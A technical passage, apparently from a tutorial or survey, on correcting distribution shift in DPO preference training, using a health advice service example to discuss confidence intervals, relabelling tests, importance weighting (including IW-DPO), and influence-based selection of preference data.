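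The method for computing the interval also matters at this sample size. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation that is poor for small samples. In simulations with 100 examples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that nominal 95% textbook intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson and textbook intervals are almost identical for 256 out of 400, but for 40 out of 40 the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

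All of these calculations treat the pairs as independent, but pairs from the same user or labels from the same clinician tend to be alike. If each user or clinician contributes $m$ pairs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within such a group, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Qiu (2026) tested this formula on language model benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates.

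For the advice service, suppose that 40 users supplied 10 pairs each and $\rho$ is 0.1. The variance almost doubles, and the interval for 64% widens to about 57% to 71%. Relying on a few clinicians could widen it further. If four of them labelled 100 pairs each, a correlation of only 0.02 would triple the variance and widen the interval to 56% to 72%. The fall from the forum figure would then no longer be statistically significant. These correlations are invented, but Qiu measured a median of 0.034 among coding tasks from the same software repository, so 0.02 is not extreme.

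### Separating changed preferences from unfamiliar pairs

A ranking accuracy of 64% has several possible explanations. One is that clinicians and forum voters have the same preferences, but the service's questions and answers are unfamiliar to the model and it ranks them less well. Another is that the model predicts what voters would choose just as well as before, at 72%, but clinicians reverse the voters' choice on 18% of pairs. If those reversals have nothing to do with the model's mistakes, its accuracy on clinicians' labels is

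$$0.72 \times 0.82 + 0.28 \times 0.18 = 0.64.$$

The service's pairs might also be harder. Two answers from the same model can be so close in quality that clinicians choose between them almost at random, and no model could predict those choices well. The problem could also be the choice of scoring model, since Lin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward has limited ability to generalise. If a separately trained reward model did much better on the same 400 pairs, a change in preferences would be an unlikely explanation.

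To separate the first two explanations, the developer can ask the clinicians to relabel some of the forum pairs. The prompts and responses stay the same and only the judges change. These are the accuracies to expect under each explanation:

| Pairs | Who labels them | If the pairs are unfamiliar | If preferences differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Forum voters | 72% | 72% |
| Forum | Clinicians | 72% | 64% |
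| Service | Clinicians | 64% | 64% |

With 200 relabelled pairs, the 8-point fall between the first two rows would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the developer would detect the fall roughly three times in four. Both causes can operate together, in which case the middle figure would fall in between.

The logic can be made exact. For any pair, let $\ell_V$ be the model's expected loss on the voters' labels and $\ell_C$ its expected loss on the clinicians' labels. Then

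$$L_T - L_S = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{T}[\ell_V] - \mathbb{E}_{S}[\ell_V]}_{\text{different prompts and responses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{T}[\ell_C - \ell_V]}_{\text{different preferences}}.$$

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies this split to prediction models in general. The second term averages $\ell_C - \ell_V$ over target pairs, whereas relabelling forum pairs measures it on source pairs. If clinicians and voters agree about diets but not about drug interactions, and the forum has few questions about drugs, the relabelling test will understate the preference shift.

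Choosing the pairs carefully reduces this problem. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out that one can compare two domains' labelling only on inputs that are reasonably common in both. Their method trains a classifier to tell the domains apart and gives more weight to examples the classifier cannot confidently assign to either. The developer could use the same idea to choose forum pairs for relabelling. For service questions with no forum counterpart, the developer could instead run the test in the other direction, by having forum voters label some service pairs.

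*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) offers a formal test for a difference in labels that needs no relabelling. But the test requires separate portions of the data to train a classifier, estimate density ratios and compute the test statistic, so each portion of a 400-pair sample would be small.

### How much disagreement is just noise?

Relabelling always produces some disagreement, because people disagree with others in their own group and sometimes with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored information about users, asked ten participants to judge the same responses again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. So if clinicians overturn 30% of the forum labels, that alone is not evidence of a preference shift.

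Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, ran something close to the relabelling test on MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs. To get a clear verdict from each group, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The groups preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of these. In a second comparison, between a benchmark's creators and recruited experts, the corresponding figure was 8.5% of 246 items.

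Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs that produce unanimous groups are probably easier. But two people can also agree by chance. If everyone, expert or not, had the same 80% chance of preferring the better response in every pair, the groups would still choose opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs that passed Jha's filter. So the result is compatible with a real difference between experts and crowdworkers, but does not establish one. The filter also removes most pairs. If it removed the same proportion of 400 relabelled pairs, only about 110 would be left, including around ten reversals.

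A better measure subtracts the disagreement within each group. Let $p_C$ and $p_V$ be the probabilities that a random clinician and a random voter prefer the first response in a pair. If $d_{CV}$ is the chance that a clinician and a voter disagree, and $d_{CC}$ and $d_{VV}$ are the chances that two clinicians or two voters disagree, then

$$d_{CV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{CC} + d_{VV}\big) = (p_C - p_V)^2.$$

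In the earlier health question, 70% of voters but only 20% of clinicians prefer the bold answer, so a clinician and a voter disagree 62% of the time. Two voters disagree 42% of the time and two clinicians 32%, an average of 37%. The disagreement between groups exceeds this average by 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 difference in preferences. With no preference shift, this excess would be zero however noisy the labels were. The drawback is that each pair needs two independent labels from each group.

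If the developer already suspects that clinicians prefer caution, one new label per pair is enough to test this. Suppose clinicians disagree with the voters' choice on 80 of 200 pairs. If these disagreements were only noise, clinicians would choose the more cautious answer in about half of them, so choosing it in 55 of the 80 would be strong evidence of a preference shift. This assumes that both labels are single judgements. A forum label that summarises dozens of votes is much less noisy than one clinician's choice, so noise alone could then produce an uneven split.

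### How the sample was drawn

A confidence interval accounts for the random error in sampling 400 pairs, but not for the bias from sampling the wrong users or the wrong week.

Such samples often come from early users, who can be unrepresentative. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), health topics were 33% more common in participants' conversations with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while programming topics were 52% less common. A rise of a third would take the advice service's health share from 60% at launch to 80% later. A sample of 400 launch prompts would give a narrow interval of about 55% to 65%, well below the later share.

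The studies differ on where such changes come from. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that individual participants brought a wider range of topics over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes population trends among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot to differences between people who started at different times, rather than to changes in individual behaviour. If the second pattern holds for the advice service, following the original users for longer would not capture the change, because it would come from people who joined later.

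Other convenient samples can also be unrepresentative. Staff who write test prompts may concentrate on known weaknesses and describe symptoms more precisely than patients do. One week of traffic may coincide with a flu outbreak or a drug recall. Pairs from volunteered feedback leave out users who don't give any.

A random draw from several weeks of logs, with a limit on the number of pairs per user, avoids most of this. Recording the date, user, model version and annotator for every pair also helps the developer check for clustering and see whether results change over time. Once the service is running, unlabelled prompts are easy to collect, and the developer can use the classifier test to compare the 400 sampled prompts with a fresh batch from the logs. Accuracy clearly above 50% would mean that the sample no longer resembles the traffic. The logs can't be used to check the labels in this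 way. If all 400 labels came from clinicians at a single hospital, the developer would need labels from clinicians elsewhere to find out whether the first group's preferences are typical.

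## Can the target sample be used to reweight the source data?

The 400 prompts from the advice service show that about 80% of its questions concern health, compared with 10% in the forum data. The developer could keep all 10,000 forum pairs and make the health pairs count for more in training. This is importance weighting, and it follows from rewriting the target loss. Multiplying and dividing each term by the source probability gives

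$$L_T(\theta) = \sum p_T\,\ell = \sum p_S\,\frac{p_T}{p_S}\,\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p_S}[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{p_T(x,y_1,y_2,b)}{p_S(x,y_1,y_2,b)}.$$

If the developer multiplies the loss on each forum pair by its importance weight $w$, the average over forum pairs becomes an estimate of the loss in deployment. This works whether the prompts, the responses or the labels have shifted. It does require coverage, meaning that every kind of pair that can occur in the service must have some chance of occurring in the forum data. (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use such weights against policy drift instead.)

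### Weights for the prompt mix

Suppose for now that only the share of health questions differs. The other factors in a pair's probability cancel, which leaves a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 for every health pair and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for every other pair. With the average losses from the earlier example, 0.65 on health questions and 0.45 on the rest, the weighted loss is

$$0.1 \times 8 \times 0.65 + 0.9 \times 0.22 \times 0.45 = 0.61,$$

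which is exactly the target loss. Small errors in the count hardly matter. If the true health share were 76% or 84%, the result would move by less than 0.01.

The cost is precision. After weighting, 1,000 health pairs carry 80% of the total weight and the other 9,000 pairs share the remaining 20%. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision:

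$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{1{,}000 \times 8^2 + 9{,}000 \times 0.22^2} \approx 1{,}550.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5 per pair, the weighted average has a standard error of about 0.013, compared with 0.025 for the 400 target pairs. The forum data would therefore still be as informative as a target sample roughly four times as large, provided that the share of health questions was the only difference between the two sources.

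Correcting for finer differences reduces the effective sample size further. Suppose that drug interactions account for 40% of the service's questions but only 50 of the forum pairs. Each of those pairs then needs a weight of 80, the other 950 health pairs need 4.2 each, and the effective sample size falls to about 300, which is smaller than the target sample.

A cap on the weights (clipping) helps here too:

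| Weights on the 10,000 forum pairs | Effective sample size | Share of total weight on drug interactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Health 8, the rest 0.22 | 1,550 | 4% |
| Drug interactions 80, other health 4.2, the rest 0.22 | 300 | 40% |
| The same, with a cap of 10 | 1,900 | 8% |

The cap makes the estimate much more stable, but it gives drug interactions only a fifth of the influence they should have. The best cap depends on how much data the developer has, because large weights are safer with more data. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the cap as a function of the sample size.

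### Labels that clinicians would reverse

Weighting the source data to match the target prompt mix can make a preference shift worse. On the earlier health question, 70% of forum voters but only 20% of clinicians prefer the bold answer. A weight of 8 applies to every label on that question, so 70% of the weighted labels still favour the bold answer, and the best fit is the same as without weights.

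Weighting also gives such labels more influence over the rest of the model. If clinicians would reverse 180 of the 1,000 health labels and no others, weighting raises those labels' share of the total weight from 1.8% to 14.4%.

Weights that also depend on the label can correct this in principle. On this question, the weights of bold-preferred labels would be multiplied by an extra 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 and those of cautious-preferred labels by an extra 0.8/0.3 = 2.67, which turns a 70–30 split into 20–80. If every health question followed this pattern, the effective sample size would fall from 1,550 to about 710.

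That correction works only if the forum data contains enough labels favouring the cautious answer. If each forum label is the majority of 25 votes, the cautious answer wins such a pair less than 2% of the time, and the labels favouring it would need to be weighted by a factor of about 46. If it never wins, there are no such labels to weight. The developer would also have to know where clinicians and voters disagree, and 400 pairs can show this only for broad types of question.

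### Estimating weights for individual pairs

So far the developer has chosen the categories by hand. A classifier can assign a weight to each example without them. The classifier two-sample test already trains one to distinguish service prompts from forum prompts, and Bayes' rule converts its output into a density ratio. If the classifier learned from $n_T$ target and $n_S$ source prompts and gives a prompt the probability $c(x)$ of coming from the service, then

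$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}.$$

With equal numbers of prompts, an ideal classifier that could recognise only the topic would give health prompts a probability of 0.89, and therefore a weight of 8. The weight rises steeply if the classifier is overconfident. A probability of 0.95 would give a weight of 19, and 0.99 would give 99.

Liu and colleagues handle this by first estimating a relative density ratio, which compares the target distribution with a mixture of source and target. For an equal mixture, the relative ratio is

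$$\phi = \frac{2w}{1 + w},$$

which can never exceed 2. They cap the estimate of $\phi$ slightly below its limit and convert it back with $w = \phi/(2 - \phi)$. Their convergence guarantees cover prompt shift only, and they require the unlabelled samples from both distributions to grow with the labelled source data. For the advice service this is a manageable requirement, since its logs can supply thousands of prompts. But a classifier that is to detect preference shift has to learn from labelled pairs, and there are only 400 of those from the service. (*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* also scores training examples with classifiers, as part of a robust method.)

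Kernel mean matching does without a classifier. It chooses weights that make the weighted source sample resemble the target sample on average. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two examples, and the method minimises

$$\mathbf{w}^\top K \mathbf{w} - 2\,\mathbf{k}^\top \mathbf{w},$$

where $K$ holds the similarities between source examples, and $\mathbf{k}$ holds each source example's total similarity to the target examples, scaled for the sizes of the two samples. The second term favours source examples that resemble the target sample. The first stops a cluster of near-identical source examples from collecting too much weight. The weights must lie between zero and a cap, and their average must be close to one.

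### Dynamic importance weighting

Both estimators need a description of each example in which similar examples are close together. Raw text and images don't provide one, but the internal features of a trained network might. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes the circular dependency this creates, in which the developer needs weights to train the network and a trained network to estimate the weights. If the network is first trained without weights, its features are biased towards the source data.

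For each small batch of training data, dynamic importance weighting uses the current network to describe the examples, sets their weights by kernel mean matching, and then trains the network for one step with those weights held constant. The recommended version describes each example by a single number, its current loss.

In one image classification experiment, 40% of the training labels were wrong at random and the target sample was 1,000 correctly labelled images. Accuracy was 44.3% with kernel mean matching on the raw images, 76.4% with fixed weights based on losses, and 80.4% with dynamic weights. The network gave mislabelled images weights close to zero.

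The gains were much smaller when the classes had changed in frequency, which is closer to the advice service's prompt shift. When some classes were 100 times rarer in training than others, accuracy was 83.5% without weights and 84.0% with dynamic weights, a difference well within the variation between runs. Even the exact weights gave 83.3%. When some classes were 200 times rarer, dynamic weighting did somewhat better, with 81.4% against 79.1% without weights.

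### IW-DPO

*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift* adapts this method to preference pairs under the name IW-DPO. Training repeats these steps:

1. Compute the log-probabilities of the responses in a batch of source pairs and in the target pairs, under the current model and the reference policy.
2. Reduce each pair to its current DPO loss (IW-DPO-L) or to the implicit rewards of its two responses (IW-DPO-R).
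3. Use a density-ratio estimator to compare the source numbers with the target numbers and give each source pair a weight.
4. Multiply each source pair's DPO loss by its weight, average the results and update the model.

The target pairs influence only the weights. The model never trains on their labels directly.

The poster version describes three experiments. In each, the training data mixed relevant and irrelevant examples, and the test used only the relevant kind:

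| Goal | Training data | Test data | Main shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless responses | Helpful but harmful responses, plus helpful and harmless ones | Helpful and harmless responses | Responses |
| Science questions | Science-fiction prompts, plus science prompts | Science prompts | Prompts |
| Cultural preferences | Labels reflecting American culture, plus labels reflecting Indian culture | Labels reflecting Indian culture | Preferences |

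Overall, the win rate was about 4% higher than with standard DPO. The improvement was larger for harmlessness and science than for cultural labels, and performance fell as the shift became more severe. The poster gives no exact size for the target samples, describing them only as "much smaller" than the training sets, so the 4% figure is a poor guide to what 400 pairs could achieve.

These tests are also easier than the advice service's problem because the training data already contained examples from the target distribution, and the method only had to find them. The forum data, by contrast, contain no clinicians' labels and no answers from the developer's model. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* that researchers usually evaluate importance weighting under controlled shifts of this kind,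 where the weights can be estimated reliably.

### What a single loss can and cannot identify

Reducing a pair to its loss makes the weights much easier to estimate, but it discards the topic, so a health pair and a travel pair with the same loss get the same weight. In the running example, health pairs had an average loss of 0.65 and general pairs 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the losses in each group were roughly normally distributed, a health pair with the average loss for its group would get a weight of about 1.06 instead of 8, and a general pair with the average loss for its group would get about 0.95 instead of 0.22.

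The weighted loss would still be correct for the current model, because the weights match the distribution of losses. But an update depends on the gradient, and two pairs with the same loss can have very different gradients. Fang and colleagues prove that weights computed from a description of each example equal the true importance weights when the description preserves all the information in the example, which a loss doesn't. They argue that matching losses is enough for training classifiers, and their results on mislabelled images support this. But those images suit the method unusually well, because wrong labels tend to have high losses, while the correctly labelled target sample has mostly low ones.

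For the advice service, the target pairs would have higher losses than the forum pairs, so matching would give more weight to forum pairs with high losses. Some of these would be pairs in which the cautious answer unexpectedly won, which are the ones the developer wants. Others would be pairs on which a voter made a mistake. The extra weight on these mistakes might be one reason for the smaller gain on cultural labels, though the poster does not test this.

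The two implicit rewards preserve more information than the loss. They can distinguish a pair whose responses have both become more likely from one whose responses have both become less likely, even if the losses are equal. The poster reports clearer differences between weights with this version. However, its formula for the two rewards omits the label, so the weights can reflect a preference shift only if the developer lists the preferred response first in every pair.

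At the start of training, all pairs have the same loss and the same implicit rewards, so neither version provides a reason to weight one source pair more than another until the model has begun to learn from the source data.

### A faster version

Dynamic importance weighting is slow because it fully solves the matching problem for every batch, even though the next update makes the solution out of date. The accelerated 2026 version starts from the previous weights and usually takes a single gradient step, then adjusts the result to satisfy the constraints. Fang and colleagues report that this reduced training time per epoch (one pass through the training data) by about 20–75% on small image datasets and by more than 95% on the much larger ImageNet. They note that IW-DPO still has the older method's computational burden.

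Their framework can also measure the mismatch between source and target in several ways. On images with 40% random label noise, they varied the size of the target sample:

| Correctly labelled target images | Original method | Accelerated, kernel mean matching | Accelerated, KL divergence | Accelerated, squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.0% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 65.0% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 82.8% |
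| 1,000 | 85.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

With 10 images, the choice of estimator changed accuracy by more than 20 points, but with 100 or more it changed accuracy by at most about four. This fits reasonably well with the IW-DPO poster, which found no significant difference between estimators. The result for 10 images is not a good reason to collect only 10 preference pairs, because separating random mistakes from correct labels may require little more than learning that examples with high loss are likely to be mislabelled, and clinicians' preferences are unlikely to be that simple.

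### When the forum has no such questions

Some target examples may have no counterpart in the source data. Suppose 30% of the service's users upload laboratory results and ask what they mean, and no forum member has done this. Calculating the importance weight for such a question would require dividing by zero, and there is no forum pair to apply the weight to. The weighted loss therefore leaves out 30% of the target distribution. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that in this situation the weighted loss is lower than the target loss for every model, because the missing part always has a positive loss.

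Their generalised importance weighting splits the target loss in two:

$$L_T(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[w\,\ell]}_{\text{target pairs like the source data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_T}\big[\ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{not covered}\}\big]}_{\text{the rest}}.$$

A one-class support vector machine, an algorithm for detecting unfamiliar examples, splits the target sample into examples that the source data covers and examples that it doesn't. The covered examples help to estimate the weights for the source data, and the uncovered ones join the training data directly. In a toy problem with four regions, the source data covered two and the target sample had one example in each of all four. Ordinary importance weighting could fail completely on this problem, while the generalised version still found a good boundary.

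For the service, about 120 of the 400 target pairs would be about laboratory results, and together they would have to make up 30% of the loss. Each would count about 36 times as much as an average forum pair, so the model could easily memorise them.

With language, deciding what counts as covered also takes judgement. Almost every prompt is new word for word, so coverage has to mean that the source data contain something similar enough. The loss alone can't show this, because unrelated prompts can have the same loss. IW-DPO-L would treat a target question about laboratory results as covered if it had the same loss as a source question about travel insurance.

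### Weights based on dates

If preferences have changed gradually over time, the developer can weight labels by age without estimating any density ratio. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO, which assumes a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards change over time. It adds a single discount parameter $\gamma$ to the DPO loss, so that a label's weight decreases exponentially with its age:

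$$w = \gamma^{\,\text{age}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ per month, a two-year-old label has a weight of 0.29. If the forum produced the same number of labels every month, the effective sample size could not exceed $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma) = 39$ months' worth of labels, however long the archive was. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the limit would be nine months' worth.

Son and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed baselines that ignored time under simulated drift, and that it lost no performance when preferences were stable. It needs only the labels' dates, although a target sample could help the developer choose $\gamma$. The weights assume that newer labels are closer to the target distribution. That is plausible for a forum whose members' habits are changing, but the weights don't correct for the difference between forum voters and clinicians unless the voters are becoming more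 like clinicians.

### Do the weights survive long training?

Even perfect weights can lose their effect on a large neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, using class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights made a large difference early in training, but after enough epochs the networks trained with most of these ratios were indistinguishable from those trained without weights. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated experiments of this kind and again found that the effect faded.

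Like the proportions of prompts, the weights on source examples matter most when a model can't fit all the training data. A network large enough to classify every training example correctly can keep reducing the loss on each one, whatever its weight.

A simplified version of DPO shows why the effect fades. If the margin $m$ of each pair could grow independently, gradient descent would increase it at a rate proportional to $w/(1 + e^m)$. After a long time $t$, in suitable units, this gives

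$$m \approx \log(wt) = \log t + \log w.$$

The margin of a health pair with a weight of 8 would exceed that of a general pair with a weight of 0.22 by $\log 36$, or about 3.6. This gap stays constant while both margins keep growing, so it becomes less important relative to them. Byrd and Lipton cite a proof that, for linear models, the decision boundary approaches one that depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

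L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton consider this unsatisfactory because the weights' influence then depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty.

Later work is less pessimistic. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain mathematically why the weights' effect fades, based on the solutions that gradient descent tends to find and the margins they produce. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes how, when training stops after a finite number of steps, the weights can still affect generalisation through the margin and the balance between source and target.

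DPO is vulnerable to the same fading, since a dataset with one label per pair lets margins widen indefinitely, but DPO runs are often short, which helps. At the first step, when every margin is zero, a health pair with a weight of 8 counts 36 times as much in the gradient as a general pair with a weight of 0.22. Fixed weights for the prompt mix have their full effect at this point, but IW-DPO's estimated weights do not, because the losses and implicit rewards are still the same for every pair.

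Weights of zero are an exception to this fading, because a pair with zero weight never contributes to an update. This may be why dynamic importance weighting kept working on mislabelled images. Fang and colleagues found that, with weights close to zero on those images, the network largely avoided learning the wrong labels while it fitted the correct ones.

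## Can the target sample pick out the most useful source pairs?

Giving a source pair zero weight leaves it out of training, so the developer of the advice service could also use the 400 target pairs to decide which of the 10,000 forum pairs to keep. Density-ratio weights would base that decision on how common each kind of pair is in the service. Influence is a more direct measure, because it estimates how much training on a pair would lower the loss on the target sample. A forum pair that closely resembles the service's traffic can still have almost no influence if the model already ranks its two answers correctly by a wide margin.

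### Influence after one gradient step

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the DPO loss on source pair $i$, and $\bar g_T$ the average gradient over the target sample. One step of gradient descent on pair $i$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters and the target loss as follows:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_i,$$
$$\hat L_T(\theta') \approx \hat L_T(\theta) + \bar g_T^\top(\theta' - \theta) = \hat L_T(\theta) - \eta\, \bar g_T^\top g_i.$$

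The inner product $\bar g_T^\top g_i$ is the pair's influence. If it is positive, the step lowers the target loss.

The classical influence function estimates the effect of removing the pair and retraining the model. It places the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, between the two gradients. Inverting the Hessian is impractical for a large model, so *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse with the identity matrix, which gives the inner product above.

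For DPO, let $h_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. This is the direction that most quickly makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The gradient of the loss is $-\beta(1-\sigma(m_i))\,h_i$, where $m_i$ is the pair's margin, so with $n$ target pairs the influence is

$$\beta^2\,\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-\sigma(m_j)\big)\,h_j\right]^\top h_i.$$

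The factor $1-\sigma(m_i)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong label, so a pair loses most of its influence once the model has learned it.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Raising the first makes cautious answers more likely, and raising the second makes detailed answers more likely. Every margin is zero, $\beta$ is 1, and every target pair has $h = (0.8, 0.2)$, because clinicians care mostly about caution and slightly about detail. Here is the effect of one step on each of two forum pairs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting loss of 0.693:

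| Answer that won on the forum | $h_i$ | Influence | Predicted target loss | Actual target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and detailed | (1, 0.5) | ¼ × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.225 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Bold and detailed | (−1, 0.5) | ¼ × (−0.8 + 0.1) = −0.175 | 0.711 | 0.711 |

The second pair is harmful even though voters and clinicians agree about detail. The approximation holds only for small steps. With a learning rate of 10, it would predict a negative loss for the first pair, which is impossible. Influence also changes during training, so a ranking from one checkpoint may be wrong at the next.

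### Are the highest-scoring pairs the best?

The obvious rule is to keep the pairs with the highest influence. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs (in the role of the target sample) and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, for five epochs. At each epoch they scored the training pairs, split them into thirds and continued DPO on each third separately:

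| Third of the training pairs | Loss on the test pairs | Average margin on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest influence | Rose | Fell below zero |
| Middle | Fell steadily | Rose |
| Highest influence | Fell, then rose | Kept rising |

They conclude that the highest-influence pairs cause overfitting, and propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs whose scores lie between a lower and an upper threshold. They reason that because preference labels are subjective, the validation gradient is an imperfect guide to what people want, and the pairs that match it best may match its errors.

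The proposed explanation for the loss and the average margin rising together is that a few margins become very large while most shrink. If one margin in ten goes from 1 to 11 and the others fall from 1 to 0.5, the average margin rises to 1.55 and the average loss rises from 0.31 to 0.43. The opposite pattern would produce similar curves. If nine margins rise from 1 to 3 and one falls from 1 to −5, the average margin rises to 2.2 and the average loss to 0.54. The model would then have improved on most pairs and become very confident about one mistake, so these averages can't establish which explanation is right.

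The experiment also doesn't show that the selection overfitted the validation set in particular. Showing that would require the loss on the 3,000 validation pairs to keep falling while the loss on the 300 test pairs rose, but the reported curves cover only the test pairs. Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that errors in the validation labels make the highest and lowest scores less reliable. But if the errors add equal noise to every score, the highest-scoring pairs would still have a higher true influence, on average, than those in the middle, so the case for selecting the middle pairs rests on the experiments.

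Those experiments also involve no distribution shift, because all three sets come from the same dataset. Under a shift, the truncated rule could discard the pairs the developer needs. The forum has 1,000 health pairs, and many of those in which the cautious answer won could be among the 3,333 highest-scoring pairs, which the rule removes when it keeps only the middle third. A developer who uses truncation should therefore check which topics the upper threshold excludes.

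### Cheaper scores

Scoring 5,000 pairs with exact gradients took almost 10 hours for Llama-3.2-1B on one H100 GPU. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose two substitutes that need no gradients for individual pairs:

- The loss difference (LossDiff) is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under an auxiliary model trained on the validation set. If the auxiliary model were one small gradient step away from the current one, this would be proportional to influence.
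- The implicit reward margin (IRM) is the pair's current margin $m_i$, and needs no validation data at all.

The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range of both scores. Scoring took about five minutes, excluding training of the auxiliary model. At the first checkpoint, the combined selection overlapped with the exact one by 77–78%, but some overlap is expected by chance because both rules keep a large share of the data. By the fifth epoch, the margin correlated with influence at only 0.06 in Llama-3.2-1B, yet the two selections still overlapped by 55%.

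The main experiments used 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. Training on the selected pairs gave better results than training on everything. These are win rates for Llama-3.1-8B after DPO, in per cent, against the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone:

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.61 | 78.41 | 73.75 | 81.39 |
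| Random 64% | 74.83 | 75.93 | 68.13 | 81.27 |
| 64% chosen by LossDiff-IRM | 83.97 | 87.08 | 86.88 | 88.40 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement over training on everything of 11.42% for this model and 13.58% across all models and methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain is 8.8 percentage points, and the largest part of it comes from Vicuna-Bench, which has only 80 prompts. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the UltraFeedback win rate rose from 61.41 to 67.32, but a competing method beat LossDiff-IRM on three of the four benchmarks.

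The comparison also gives selection an advantage, because LossDiff-IRM uses information from the 12,227 validation pairs and the model trained on "all" pairs doesn't. These results therefore don't show whether the developer of the advice service would do better to use the 400 clinician-labelled pairs to select forum pairs or simply to add those 400 pairs to the training data.

### What happens with only 400 target pairs

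The error in the average target gradient shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so scores based on 400 pairs would be about 2.7 times as noisy as those based on 3,000, and about 5.5 times as noisy as those based on 12,227.

Selecting the pairs with the highest scores also favours pairs whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose that no forum pair has any real influence on the target loss, and that the estimated influences are independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$. The top third would still have an average score of about $1.1s$, and the best of the 10,000 pairs would score nearly $4s$. If the developer trained on the top third, the loss on the same 400 target pairs would probably fall, but the loss in the service would not.

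In practice the errors are correlated, because similar pairs have similar gradients. Even if clinicians are indifferent to length, the longer answer could easily win 54% of the 400 pairs by chance. The average gradient would then point slightly towards longer answers, which would raise the score of every forum pair in which the longer answer won. Thousands of those pairs could enter the training set, and the model would learn a preference that clinicians don't have.

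One robustness test offers some indirect reassurance about small samples. Zhang and colleagues flipped 10–40% of the validation labels before selecting pairs. Performance declined, but in many cases it was still better than with the full dataset. When margins are near zero, flipping 40% of labels at random preserves the direction of the expected gradient but shrinks it to a fifth of its length, so 12,227 such labels are very roughly as informative as 490 clean ones. But random flips do not reproduce the biases of a small sample drawn from a few users or clinicians.

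### Learning the weights during training

Instead of scoring the pairs once, a developer can adjust their weights throughout training. Bilevel reweighting does this with two nested problems:

$$\min_{w}\; \hat L_T\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

An inner loop trains the model on the weighted source pairs, and an outer loop changes the weights to lower the target loss.

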